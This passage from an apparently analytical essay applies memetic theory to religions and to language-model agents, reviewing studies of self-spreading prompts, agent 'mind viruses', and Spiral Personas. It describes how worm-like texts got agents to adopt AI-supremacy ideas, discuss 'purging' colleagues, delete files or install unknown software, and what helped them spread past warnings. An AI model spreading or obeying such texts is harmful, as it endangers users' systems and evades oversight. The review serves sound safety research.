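The third condition is much harder to meet. A researcher would need many religions, some with the duty to seek converts and some without it, and records of how each fared. If eight in ten surviving religions had this duty, that would suggest selection only if the share were lower among religions that died out. Vanished religions have often left few records, and the survivors are not independent of one another. Christianity and Islam both have the duty, but they also share a great deal of older tradition, so they can't count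 as two separate cases.

The duty also comes with everything else about a religion. Dennett's review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* explains that, in Godfrey-Smith's scheme, differences in reproduction may depend more or less on the intrinsic character of the things that reproduce. The less they depend on it, the more the outcome resembles drift, as when a religion spreads because its followers have better ships. A chain letter has no such outside advantage, so there are fewer rival explanations to rule out.

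Large religions may not form the right kind of population for a Darwinian explanation. Godfrey-Smith suggests that cultural items behave less like a population of competing individuals as a society becomes more structured and power more unequal. If a council changes a creed, millions of believers may follow, and the change reflects one decision rather than many separate acts of copying. Dennett agrees that this makes large systems such as theories and religions less suited to most Darwinian explanations, which is a considerable concession because religion was Dawkins's longest example. He sees more scope for memes in the earliest days of culture and in simple units such as words.

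Intentions and preferences are also much stronger rival explanations here than they are for chain letters. Missionaries generally say they preach because they believe it saves souls. Founders wanted followers, and many believers want their friends and children to share their faith. Similarly, when a political movement tells its members to recruit, its leaders openly want it to grow. All these people would have had reason to include the duty to spread the idea even if that duty had never undergone selection.

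A memeticist can reply that believers got their wish to save souls from the doctrine, just as the reader of a chain letter got her worry from the letter. That may well be true, but the memeticist still has to show that doctrines which instil this wish displaced doctrines which don't, and that is the third condition again. Printed tracts would be a better place to look for such evidence than whole religions. Printers often reissued them with changes, and libraries hold enough copies for someone to trace the versions and count the editions of those that urge readers to pass the tract on.

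## Text that gets itself copied by language-model agents

A self-propagating prompt is text that leads the agent reading it to pass the same text, or its gist, to other agents, much as a chain letter leads people to send it on. Researchers who study how people pass on information rarely see every copy and almost never see the copies that went no further, but they can record both when language-model agents do the copying. Such a prompt is a replicator in Dawkins's full sense only if it passes its own structure into the copies, and it can evolve by selection only if it also has variants that spread at different rates.

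In 2024 several groups showed that a text could act as a worm, getting AI email assistants and other connected agents to pass it on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the email experiments proved only that such a worm is feasible under controlled conditions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to human culture, in which one agent has to persuade another to take up an idea. All four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or belong to its fellowship programme. They call such an idea a mind virus and an agent that has adopted it infected. Some of the ideas they tried were benign, although both terms suggest harm.

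### Six agents on one project

In one set of experiments, six agents shared a software project. They could take tasks from a common queue, write files, run commands and send one another private messages, and each kept notes in a memory file. The researchers gave one agent different standing instructions, which contained an idea and the drive to spread it, and left it messaging as its only tool. Each agent ran for 30 turns. In one arrangement, this agent could message all the others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest, so the idea needed two hops to reach most of the group.

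The two benign ideas were concern for whale welfare and concern for AI welfare. The two harmful ones were that a particular country (China, the United States or Germany, in separate trials) should dominate the world and that AI systems should free themselves from humans and rule them.

The researchers used the agents' notes to find out which had adopted an idea. Near the end, each agent was warned that it was about to lose its context and given one last turn to write down what was important to it. A language model then scored the notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. In the whale trials, an agent that retold a story about whales and passed it along scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a plan to help whales.

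This scale measures conviction rather than copying. An agent that relayed a message word for word would count as uninfected, while one that built its own campaign from a hint about whales would count as fully infected. The results can show that agents take up one another's causes, but not that anything was copied. Sperber could accept all of these results, since an agent may rebuild a cause from what it already knows about whales.

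The benign ideas spread in nearly every model, but the harmful ones spread only in some. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not. In one trial, a group of Haiku agents wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. Gemini agents with the AI supremacy idea abandoned their tasks, and some discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined them. The most harmful actions were rare. An agent sent commands to the cloud system it was running on in only one of twenty trials.

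An idea that had to pass through an intermediary usually failed to spread at the second hop. Much of the spread in the fully connected groups therefore came directly from the agent the researchers had infected. Edmonds would have counted this direct spread as a single generation of copies, however many agents it reached.

### Chains of agents that forget

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a second design to follow ideas over more hops. Each agent worked in sessions in its own isolated computer environment. The researchers wiped its context between sessions, so only its files carried over. These were a memory file, which started empty, and an identity file, which described the agent's character and goals and which the system showed to the model at the start of every session. Agents could edit both. The design imitates OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents.

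In each session, an infected agent met an uninfected newcomer, and each had ten turns in which it could send messages. The newcomer counted as infected if a language model then examined its files and found instructions that would probably make it pass something on when it next ran. In most trials, the files also had to reflect the original content. Infected newcomers went on to meet new agents, and the rest dropped out. Because the number of infected agents could grow exponentially, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the hop before. The share of meetings that ended in infection estimates the probability of transmission at that hop.

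Texts from the coding trials did badly in the chain. Those for AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect any newcomers, and the whale text lasted only a few hops. The other three survived ten hops, but infected agents showed little of the original belief when the researchers asked them questions designed to bring it out. Texts that the researchers developed for the chain did better, and some lasted ten hops with most of their message intact. None of the harmful ideologies spread among Haiku agents.

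The researchers also tried four texts that each prompted an action instead of spreading a belief: leaving an advertisement for a made-up cryptocurrency in a file, secretly labeling a user's files, deleting files, and installing software from an unknown source. All four spread in both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and their infection rates hardly changed after a small drop at the second hop. A text meant to leak secrets never spread among Haiku agents.

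Models responded differently to these action texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a text into its identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although less so when its identity file was empty. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding trials, was about as susceptible as Haiku. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its resistance. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers developed their texts on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and other models might have been more susceptible to texts developed for them.

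### How many encounters a text needs

Suppose that an infected agent passes a text on with probability $p$ each time it meets an uninfected one, and that it has $m$ such meetings. It then infects

$$R = m\,p$$

others on average, and the text spreads if $R$ is greater than 1, or in other words if each host meets more than $1/p$ others. The same rule governs a story that people tell their friends.

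For the action texts, $p$ depended heavily on where the host had stored the text:

| Where the host kept the text | Newcomer infected | Host failed to pass it on | Newcomer failed to take it up | Meetings needed ($1/p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

If every host meets three others, $R$ is 1.65 for a text in the identity file and 0.51 for a text in another file. Starting from 100 hosts, the fifth round produces about 1,220 new hosts if the text is in the identity file and about three if it is in another file. In the experiments, 88 per cent of infected agents had the text in the identity file, so the average probability was about 50 per cent and the threshold was close to two meetings.

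Most of the difference comes from agents that never tried to pass the text on. When an agent stored the text in an ordinary file, the file was still there in the next session, but the agent often missed or ignored it. Dawkins counted longevity among the qualities of a good replicator, but a lasting copy produces no further copies if no agent reads it.

The threshold only describes averages. If every host meets exactly two others and passes the text on 55 per cent of the time, $R$ is 1.1, so the number of hosts should grow. But a line that starts from a single host has about a 67 per cent chance of dying out, because the first few hosts may fail to pass the text on. The threshold also assumes a supply of uninfected agents. With three meetings each and the same 55 per cent rate, growth stops once about 39 per cent of the population is infected, because too many of the agents that hosts meet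 already have the text.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated contacts, limited capacity and failures with a shared cause can also shift the threshold, so nobody can calculate it for a real system from the success rates of single steps. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimates $R$ at between 21 and 32 for agents with five contacts each, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. The model assumes that only 5 per cent of infected agents recover in each cycle, so a typical host has about twenty cycles in which to infect others. If half recovered in each cycle, the results would imply values of only about 1.6 to 2.4.

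*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) also counts few transmissions per infected agent. It simulates groups of people whose personal assistants never communicate directly, but read documents that other people's assistants have written. In the largest simulations, agents infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. But 53 per cent of infected agents infected nobody, while a fifth of them caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. In one run, a single document directly or indirectly caused 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps.

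### What stops the spread

A short warning stopped nearly all of the spread in the chains. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the newcomers' identity files, explaining that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves and telling the newcomers to refuse to pass them on. None of the action texts could then spread. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to clean up their own files.

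The researchers then tried more than 150 texts on Haiku agents to find one that could get past the warning, but none got further than one hop. They think the warning works because every text they could produce needed a clear instruction to spread, which is what the warning tells agents to look for. The warning may not hold against a more determined search. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 test jobs to find a text that spread among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had also looked resistant at first.

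Agents were also less likely to spread a text if they had something else to do. Those with a coding task often turned to their project files and dropped the text. Dawkins expected memes to compete for the time and attention of brains, and here the texts competed with programming tasks. A strong personality didn't protect agents from the action texts, however. One agent that talked like a pirate took up the text and replied in character.

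The researchers next built a simulated social network where agents communicate through public posts. An agent had to read a post, store its message, lose its context and then write a new post that infected another agent. After extensive searching, the researchers found no text that could do this, even when the message was harmless. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and the posts they wrote mixed the message with ideas from other posts. The researchers had partial success only when an ordinary computer program copied the text into the agent's files. About 60 per cent of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash then completed one hop, but the researchers did not test further hops.

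They also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, in a collection of 1.4 million posts ending in March 2026. After removing a spam campaign, they searched for phrases that might indicate an attempt to spread something, and used a language model to narrow the results to about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. They then looked for later posts with the same links or similar wording.

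One or a few accounts had written most of the posts in several groups that at first looked like successful spread. The largest group asked agents to post in a particular forum and to repeat the request. Seven accounts posted the request at the same steady rate, and a few other agents did as it asked. When the seven stopped, the others soon stopped too. Like the Beethoven call-sign that annoyed Dawkins, the request spread because its source kept repeating it. Posts about Crustafarianism, a religion for agents, continued slightly longer after the main account slowed down, but some of that activity may have come from people who had heard about the religion.

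Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that Moltbook probably had no successful mind virus. Their search started from explicit phrases, so they could have missed an idea that spread without any instruction to repeat it. They also point out that anyone on such a network can reach every agent by posting often, so a message has little need to travel from agent to agent. Such a message would matter more in a company where only a few agents have contact with outsiders and the important agents are several hops away.

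Removing the original is a good way to test whether a text can persist through its copies. *EVOMAL* (2026) reports such a test with coding agents that write reusable skills, store them in a library and retrieve them later. After the experimenters withdrew the attacker's entries, infection among agents running the model Qwen3 still rose to 68 per cent, because the agents had copied the harmful text into their own skills. The text could persist without the original only where agents both copied it and later retrieved the copies, a test that the Moltbook posts failed.

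### Exact copies and paraphrases

A person who retells a story nearly always changes the wording, but an agent can reproduce a long text exactly. The action texts relied on this ability, and most agents that accepted one copied it unchanged into their identity files. These copies meet Sperber's condition that the resemblance be inherited from the original. In some lines of copies, agents added their names to a list of earlier carriers, and later agents copied the list along with the text. No agent could have worked out those names for itself, just as someone retyping a chain letter could not have independently invented the same General Welch.

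The copying isn't always exact, though. Several of the ideological texts changed a great deal over ten hops. One began as a claim that AI agents depend on American civilisation and ended up being about the hardware and operating system the agents ran on. Another lost its position on the rights of AI systems and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that acknowledge one another. Dawkins accounted for such differences by defining the meme as the core that all versions share, but in these cases the core changed too.

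Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. Agents were often reluctant to delete their original identity files, so they combined the new text with what was already there. They also explained ideas to one another in their own words, which tended to make the ideas milder and easier for the next agent to accept. The texts that changed least were mostly those that agents copied word for word. The same models both copied and explained texts, so whether a self-propagating prompt behaves like a replicator depends less on the agents' abilities than on which of the two they do.

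*Share-Borne AI Virus* also found that agents summarise, reword or leave out parts of a text when they carry it on their own. In its main experiments an outside service restored the text as agents passed it on, so the high fidelity in those results wasn't due to the agents alone. Even then, agents often remembered the goal but reworded the instructions for spreading it. Among assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98 per cent kept the goal in memory, but only 71 per cent also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on.

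### Spread without the message

Papadopoulos and colleagues also saw the opposite. In some chains, the agents' answers showed less and less of the original belief while the infection rate stayed the same. This is an unusually clear case for Dennett's *cui bono* question. The researchers had wanted a text that promoted a particular belief, and the later versions no longer did. The agents had no obvious use for the text, and it would not have helped anyone who had given them work. Its main remaining effect was to produce more copies, which brings it close to Dawkins's idea of a cultural trait that benefits only itself.

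The experiment's design accounts for part of this result. An agent stayed in the chain if its files would probably make it spread something, whether or not they still expressed the original belief. The experiment left out agents that kept the belief but lost the instruction to spread it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counted both kinds of agent, which may be why it found goals outlasting instructions. The filter is fairly realistic, since a text that nobody passes on would disappear outside the laboratory too. But because of it, the chains show only that a text can survive the loss of its message, not that this usually happens.

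The late versions may also have suited the agents better. The one about a chain of minds encouraged agents to treat one another with respect, and language models trained to be helpful may readily agree with that. If so, agents passed it on partly because of their own dispositions, just as people pass on stories they like. Those dispositions are less able to explain the instruction to spread, because an agent that had never seen the text would have had no reason to recruit others.

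### Who did the selecting

The texts contained instructions to spread because researchers wanted texts that would spread. They used an automated search that produced variants, tested them on agents and kept the most successful. Darwin would have called this methodical selection. The variation was not blind either, because the language model that wrote the variants had access to earlier versions' results and tended to put some of the same themes into texts with very different messages. Under the four-part test for whether a feature exists for an idea's own spread, the researchers' intentions explain these instructions at least as well as selection does.

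An appendix to *Mind Viruses* has better evidence of adaptation without anyone choosing among the versions. Papadopoulos and colleagues sent the four action texts through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop. They kept only the identity file between sessions, so that any changes would accumulate in one place. All four texts were still spreading at the end. The texts about labelling files and deleting files sometimes changed, but the new versions soon died out, and most of the final copies were identical to the originals. The advertisement and the text about installing software accumulated changes. When the researchers tested the surviving versions on new agents, with 50 meetings each, some versions of these two texts were more infectious than the originals.

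This kind of evidence was missing for chain letters, because here the researchers had the lines of descent and could also measure how well each version spread. The experiment was small, though. If two versions are equally infectious and each succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a test with 50 meetings for each will show a difference of more than 10 percentage points about three times in ten. Testing several versions and picking the best makes an apparent improvement even more likely. Repeating the test with only the winning versions and several hundred meetings would settle whether they are really better.

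Even a real improvement need not be due to selection. Agents may make a message more persuasive whenever they rewrite it, just as people on Facebook deliberately added a dare they had seen in other posts. In the Price equation, that improvement would belong to the transmission term. If selection was responsible, agents should also have produced many changes that made the texts less infectious, and those versions should have left fewer descendants. The researchers have published their transcripts, so someone could check this.

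*Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites an OpenAI report that prompts which copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. The prompts had no observed effect outside the simulation. If nobody asked for the copying, they came closer to arising spontaneously than the texts in *Mind Viruses* did, but people still set up and ran the training, which is a form of selection.

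Copying can also be too accurate for evolution. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied replicators that are whole language models, not ideas that models pass on. A model that copies the file containing its own weights, the numbers it acquired in training, makes a perfect copy, so its descendants never vary and cannot evolve by selection. Hintze therefore built tiny models that write a program to copy their weights and change a few at random. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. In twelve, however, an error in the program disabled the mutation step, and no offspring differed from its parent for 20 generations. These models had taken over their populations because none of their offspring inherited a fatal mutation, but they could no longer adapt.

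A text that agents always copy exactly can become very common, but it can't get better at spreading unless somebody changes it. In the 20-hop experiment, some late versions of the advertisement contained a new passage telling agents that they were free to rewrite it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this passage may have helped the text adapt by encouraging new variants. But it would also have made agents more likely to lose the parts that made the text spread, and 20 hops are too few to tell which effect was stronger.

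## Content that drifts and recurs across language models

Language models also pass on a lot of text that contains no request for copies. One model summarises a report, another writes an article from the summary, and a third answers questions using the article. If the same ideas then appear in many places, they may have passed from model to model, or each model may have produced them independently, because companies train their models on much of the same text. A memeticist would look for chains of copying, while an attraction theorist would expect similar models to reconstruct similar ideas.

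### A telephone game for models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, put language models through the kind of transmission chain that psychologists use with people. A model received a text written by a person, with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. Each copy saw only the instruction and the latest text. With six models, 20 starting texts, three instructions and five runs of each combination, this made 1,800 chains.

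Alberto Acerbi and J. M. Stubbersfield had already run chains of this kind in 2023. According to Perez and colleagues, they found that models favour some of the same content as people, such as gender stereotypes and information about threats. The newer study added a way to estimate where a chain is heading.

Perez and colleagues measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of every text. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a score for its emotional tone, from −1 to 1. Difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of hard words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters. These measures are coarse, since a story could change completely and keep the same four scores.

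For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps, $z_{50}$, from the value in the starting text, $z_0$:

$$z_{50} = I + s\,z_0$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the same value,

$$\ell = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

which they call the position of the attractor. Its strength is $1-s$. Suppose that the line for length has an intercept $I$ of 300 characters and a slope of 0.4. The attractor is then at 500 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after 50 steps, 580 after 100 and 532 after 150, while a text of 100 characters grows to 340, 436 and 474. The folktale village follows the same formula, with an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.5, which is why it settles at 80 per cent wolves.

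Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. This makes sense, because a model that has to preserve a text's meaning adds less of its own. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and nearly all texts soon scored close to zero for toxicity.

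The attractors also depended on the model. Texts tended to get shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 8B and longer in chains of GPT-4o mini or Mixtral. A single step didn't always show where a chain would end up. When told to take inspiration, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions settled on shorter, more difficult texts. Fine-tuning also seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty. Where a chain ends up therefore depends on fine-tuning as well as on the original training text.

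A clear weakness of the method is that a straight line can give only one attractor. In chains of the two Llama models, the positivity scores clustered around two separate values. A line fitted to such results may put the attractor between the two clusters, where there are few texts. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different attractors.

As in simple chains of people, nothing selects among versions, so all the convergence comes from how the models rewrite what they receive. Griffiths and Kalish would describe the end point as the learners' prior, but Perez and colleagues avoid that term because they doubt models have priors in the way people do.

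### Models left to talk

Later work has looked at conversations, where a model has no text to preserve and often no set topic. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a company's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When these models talked to themselves, their conversations drifted into what people now call the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it as heavy with talk of consciousness and resonance. They also cite a February 2026 post, co-written by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, on the states that models reach in such conversations.

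Within one conversation, each speaker can copy and exaggerate the other's phrases. But separate conversations exchange no text, so if many of them arrive at the same themes, the themes can't have spread from one to another. The explanation must then lie in what the conversations share, which is the model and how the researchers started it.

Recurring themes are harder to interpret in groups of agents. Before testing whether a mind virus could spread through posts, Papadopoulos and colleagues let six agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro fill their simulated social network. The agents wrote at length about consciousness, continuity and digital souls, and one post offered a periodic table of "computational feelings". Nobody had asked for these subjects, but the agents could read one another's posts, so a few early posts may have influenced the rest. Running each agent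 alone on an empty network would show how much it would have written about these subjects without the others.

### Spiral Personas

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described similar themes in a setting where people carry the text from one model to another. She wanted to find out what chatbots were doing in the conversations of people who developed psychosis while using them. She searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites, and avoided using AI in case it distorted the results. Most of the people she found were not psychotic. Their cases shared a type of persona, a character that a chatbot keeps up through long conversations. These personas talked constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and Lopez named them Spiral Personas.

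In a typical case, a user later reported that a chatbot had "awakened" in early or mid-April 2025. The chatbot was nearly always ChatGPT, usually running GPT-4o. In May, the user introduced the chatbot's persona on several forums, along with a long manifesto it had written. Users often called themselves and the persona a "dyad". The pair then took up a project, such as a new forum, a campaign for AI rights or a collection of writings meant to get into the training data of future models. By July, some of these accounts posted almost nothing written by a person.

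Many dyads also published short prompts, which they called seeds, designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and they produced such a persona about half the time. A "spore" is a larger collection of information about one persona that lets a user revive it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. In many cases the chatbot itself had suggested the move.

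Users can copy a seed exactly, as they can a chain letter. The persona it produces is closer to Sperber's five-pointed star. A seed of a few lines can produce a persona that talks for months, and the model supplies nearly everything the persona says.

In a small experiment, Lopez asked several models to translate one of the messages that some personas had written almost entirely in emojis and alchemical symbols. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both read it as a message about freeing the mind and heart, although Gemini's version was much longer and added ideas of its own. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything. Every model received the same symbols, but the interpretation depended heavily on the model. Lopez concludes that the messages communicate something, but with rather poor fidelity.

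Her cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because she looked for accounts that fitted it and had no sample of ordinary users for comparison. She reports that heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to be the strongest predictors, but these traits may also be common among people who post about chatbots in general.

### The parasite reading

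Lopez compares the relationship between persona and user to symbiosis and calls it parasitism when the user comes to harm. She thinks most of the cases are parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs. She also considers whether the personas might be friends who deserve better treatment, or enemies preparing a takeover. She thinks the parasitism is mostly emergent, meaning that the behaviour spreads the personas without any plan to do so.

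Lopez treats the persona as the agent. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) instead treats it as a symptom of the replicator, which is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. On this view, a persona could express only goodwill and still belong to a pattern whose spread harms its users. This is similar to Dennett's free-floating rationales, since a plea for help may exist for a reason that the persona does not have.

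The essay then derives predictions from the study of parasites. A parasite that spreads through long contact needs its host to stay reasonably healthy, while one that can survive outside the host can do more damage and still spread. Personas that depend on months of private conversation should therefore become milder than those that get their users to post widely. Patterns that spread through training data could do the most harm, because they need the user to upload a manifesto only once.

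If models with similar training produce the same themes without any copying, most of the essay's predictions should fail:

| Prediction of the parasite reading | What independent production would lead to |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains develop for different routes, such as private chats and Reddit | Differences follow the model and the user, whatever the route |
| Habits that aid spreading, such as seeking continuity, persist while spirals and symbols drift | Both persist while the models stay the same, and both may change when the models do |
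| If companies suppress the personas, versions that evade detection appear within months | The themes disappear or return in their old form |
| Cases divide into very mild and very harmful ones | No particular division |

The prediction about strains is the easiest to refute. *Persona Parasitology* says that if the cases still look much alike in late 2026, this will be evidence against strong selection. But it also says that strains may take longer to appear if few people are affected, which would make a negative result easy to explain away. A fair test would need a new survey of the forums, with judges who classify the personas without knowing where each came from.

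The essay notes other ways the comparison could mislead. People can freely combine parts of different personas, which blurs the lines of descent. Companies replace models every few months, so a pattern may lose its host before it has time to adapt. Models can also reason about what will persuade someone, and improvements made that way would not come from selection.

Some readers of Lopez's post doubted that talk of parasites explains anything. One imagined a similar account of Christianity that would describe the words converts begin to use and the buildings where they gather, but never mention that they believe the scriptures. People who think a chatbot is a suffering mind have an ordinary reason to publish its appeals. Another reader replied that the versions that spread best will claim to be sentient whether or not they are. The objector answered that this is a psychological explanation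 too, because the claim spreads only if people believe it and act on it. Lopez maintained that an infected ant might also enjoy its infection, so users' good intentions don't settle the matter.

The objector is right that users' beliefs explain much of the spread. But they don't explain why the personas make such appeals, just as recipients' beliefs don't explain why a chain letter contains a threat. Someone may have written the appeals deliberately, or versions that included them may have been copied more often. A model's training could also make it write this way whenever a conversation turns to its inner life.

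### Independent production

Language models learn from a lot of science fiction and mystical writing, including stories about machines that wake up. As a result, two people who ask a chatbot whether it is conscious may get similar answers even if neither has seen the other's conversation. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. She noticed that users were upset and suspected theft when they found other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. People who had knowingly copied a seed would have had less reason to be surprised. She is less sure about "ache", a word that many personas used for the lack of continuity between chats, and hopes to find out whether it spread or kept arising independently.

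The timing also suggests that the model was the cause. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sudden increase at the start of April, soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI retired the model, although users soon persuaded the company to bring it back. A change in a model reaches all its users at once, whereas a copied text would ordinarily spread from user to user. However, the update could also have made chatbots more responsive to seeds already circulating.

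Overlapping training text can't be the whole explanation. Lopez believes that GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce these personas without prompting, although other companies' models had been trained on much of the same text. OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-4o probably mattered too, which would fit Perez and colleagues' findings on fine-tuning. Still, ChatGPT had so many users that it would have produced most of the cases even if other models were just as prone to them.

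The share of Spiral Personas that seeds explain depends on how often the personas appear without a seed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chats begin with a seed and half of those produce a Spiral Persona. If 5 per cent of the other chats also produce one, they add 495 to the 50 from seeded chats, and seeds account for only 9 per cent of the total. If the rate without a seed is 0.1 per cent, the other chats add about 10, and seeds account for 83 per cent. Lopez's success with half of her attempts is compatible with either result. OpenAI could estimate the rate without a seed by checking its records for which conversations began with pasted text.

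Researchers without access to those records could use models whose training data ends before 2025, when hardly any of these posts existed. They could ask the models open questions about themselves, with and without a seed, and count how often spirals, flames and awakenings appear. If the themes are common without a seed, they can arise without copying. Researchers could also look for arbitrary details that two personas share. Spirals and flames are too familiar to prove much, but a shared invented name or misspelling would be good evidence of copying, as the name General Welch is in the chain letters. To show selection as well, they would need to count how many further personas each version of a seed led to.

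The two explanations may become harder to separate over time. If companies train new models on the posts, those models may produce the themes without a seed because earlier models produced them. This would be a slow form of copying, and Lopez recommends leaving such material out of training data for that reason. *Persona Parasitology* suggests comparing personas to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Prions can arise by themselves and then spread, and personas might do the same.

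### Themes in texts made to spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues were able to make part of this comparison because they had both newly written texts and texts that had come through selection. While developing their mind viruses, they noticed that the successful texts shared an odd style that had little to do with their messages. The text about whale welfare, for example, included the line "You are the echo of depths." They identified six recurring themes, which resemble those of the Spiral Personas and the self-conversations.

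To find out where the themes came from, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5, the model that had written most of the variants, for ten new texts about each idea. They did this once with the original prompt and once with a reworded one that removed possible hints, such as references to agents losing their context. They then used Claude to check which themes appeared in the new texts and in those that had done well in the evolutionary search:

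| Theme | New texts, reworded prompt | New texts, original prompt | Texts after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Formal protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Made-up engineering language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming great unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

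For five of the six themes, the frequency in the last column is within 10 percentage points of that in new texts from the original prompt. If selection had put the themes there, they should be much more common in the last column. The sixth theme, a great unity, became much rarer, so either it made texts less successful or Kimi dropped it while revising them. Rewording the prompt had larger effects, cutting the theme of consciousness from 96 to 53 per cent and raising made-up engineering from 36 to 75. Most of the other models the researchers tried as writers produced the same themes, with Llama 3.3 the main exception.

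These figures are good evidence that the themes came mainly from the models that wrote the texts. They are weaker evidence that the themes gave the texts no advantage, because a theme that already appears in 96 per cent of new texts can hardly become more common. Resonance is more informative because it had plenty of room to rise but fell slightly. But Kimi also wrote the variants in every round of the search, so it could have kept adding a theme that selection removed, or removing one that selection favoured.

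Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore tested the themes directly. In the trials with six agents on a coding project, they had a model rewrite each text without the themes. Because any rewriting might weaken a text, they also had the model write a control version built around two of the themes. Both rewrites usually spread less well than the original, but the version without the themes did worse than the control, especially when the idea was harmful.

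In the chains of agents that forget, they also developed new texts from scratch, telling the writer to avoid the themes. Some of these spread well, so the themes aren't necessary. The themes seemed to matter little for the benign ideas and to help the harmful ones, though one text, about American dominance, did better without them. Texts that prompted an action, such as deleting files, mostly spread about as well either way. But without the themes, the cryptocurrency advertisement did much worse among Gemini 3 Flash agents, and the text about installing software did better among Haiku agents. Because the results are so uneven, the themes' average advantage is probably modest.

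The researchers suggest two reasons for it. The mystical language may make a harmful idea more acceptable to an agent, or models may associate such language with spreading a message. They tested the second possibility in two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, by comparing each model's internal activity on themed and plain versions of the same texts. The comparison gave them a pattern of activity that they could add to a model while it ran. They then gave each model a passion or belief and a tool for sending messages, and asked what it wanted to do.

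Both models sent messages much more often when the researchers added the pattern. Without it, Gemma responded to a love of books by planning a list of recommendations, but with it, Gemma wrote to another agent about Susanna Clarke's novel *Piranesi*. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that the themed texts may also have contained stronger requests to spread the idea, so the pattern could reflect those requests rather than the mystical style.

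A theme can therefore help a text spread without being there for that purpose. The themes partly meet the condition that versions with the feature spread more. They mostly fail the condition that the feature exists because earlier versions with it spread more, since models included the themes before any selection took place. Someone who saw only the finished texts could easily have mistaken the themes for adaptations.

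### A model that assumes replication

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, outline a mathematical model of memes that pass between people and language models. They take it for granted that the memes are replicators. In their model, a meme is any phrase, story frame or pattern of instructions that can replicate in this mixed population, and its share changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j - x_i\sum_j M_{ji}$$

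where $x_i$ is the share of meme $i$, $f_i$ is how well it spreads and $\bar f$ is the average for all memes. $M_{ij}$ is the rate at which meme $j$ changes into meme $i$. The term with $f_i$ represents selection, and the sums represent what a meme gains and loses as people and models alter what they pass on.

Solé and colleagues add that people soon forget the memes they encounter, while language models retain them for longer, as an archive does. The more people or models have been exposed to a meme, the more variants of it they produce, most of them close to the original.

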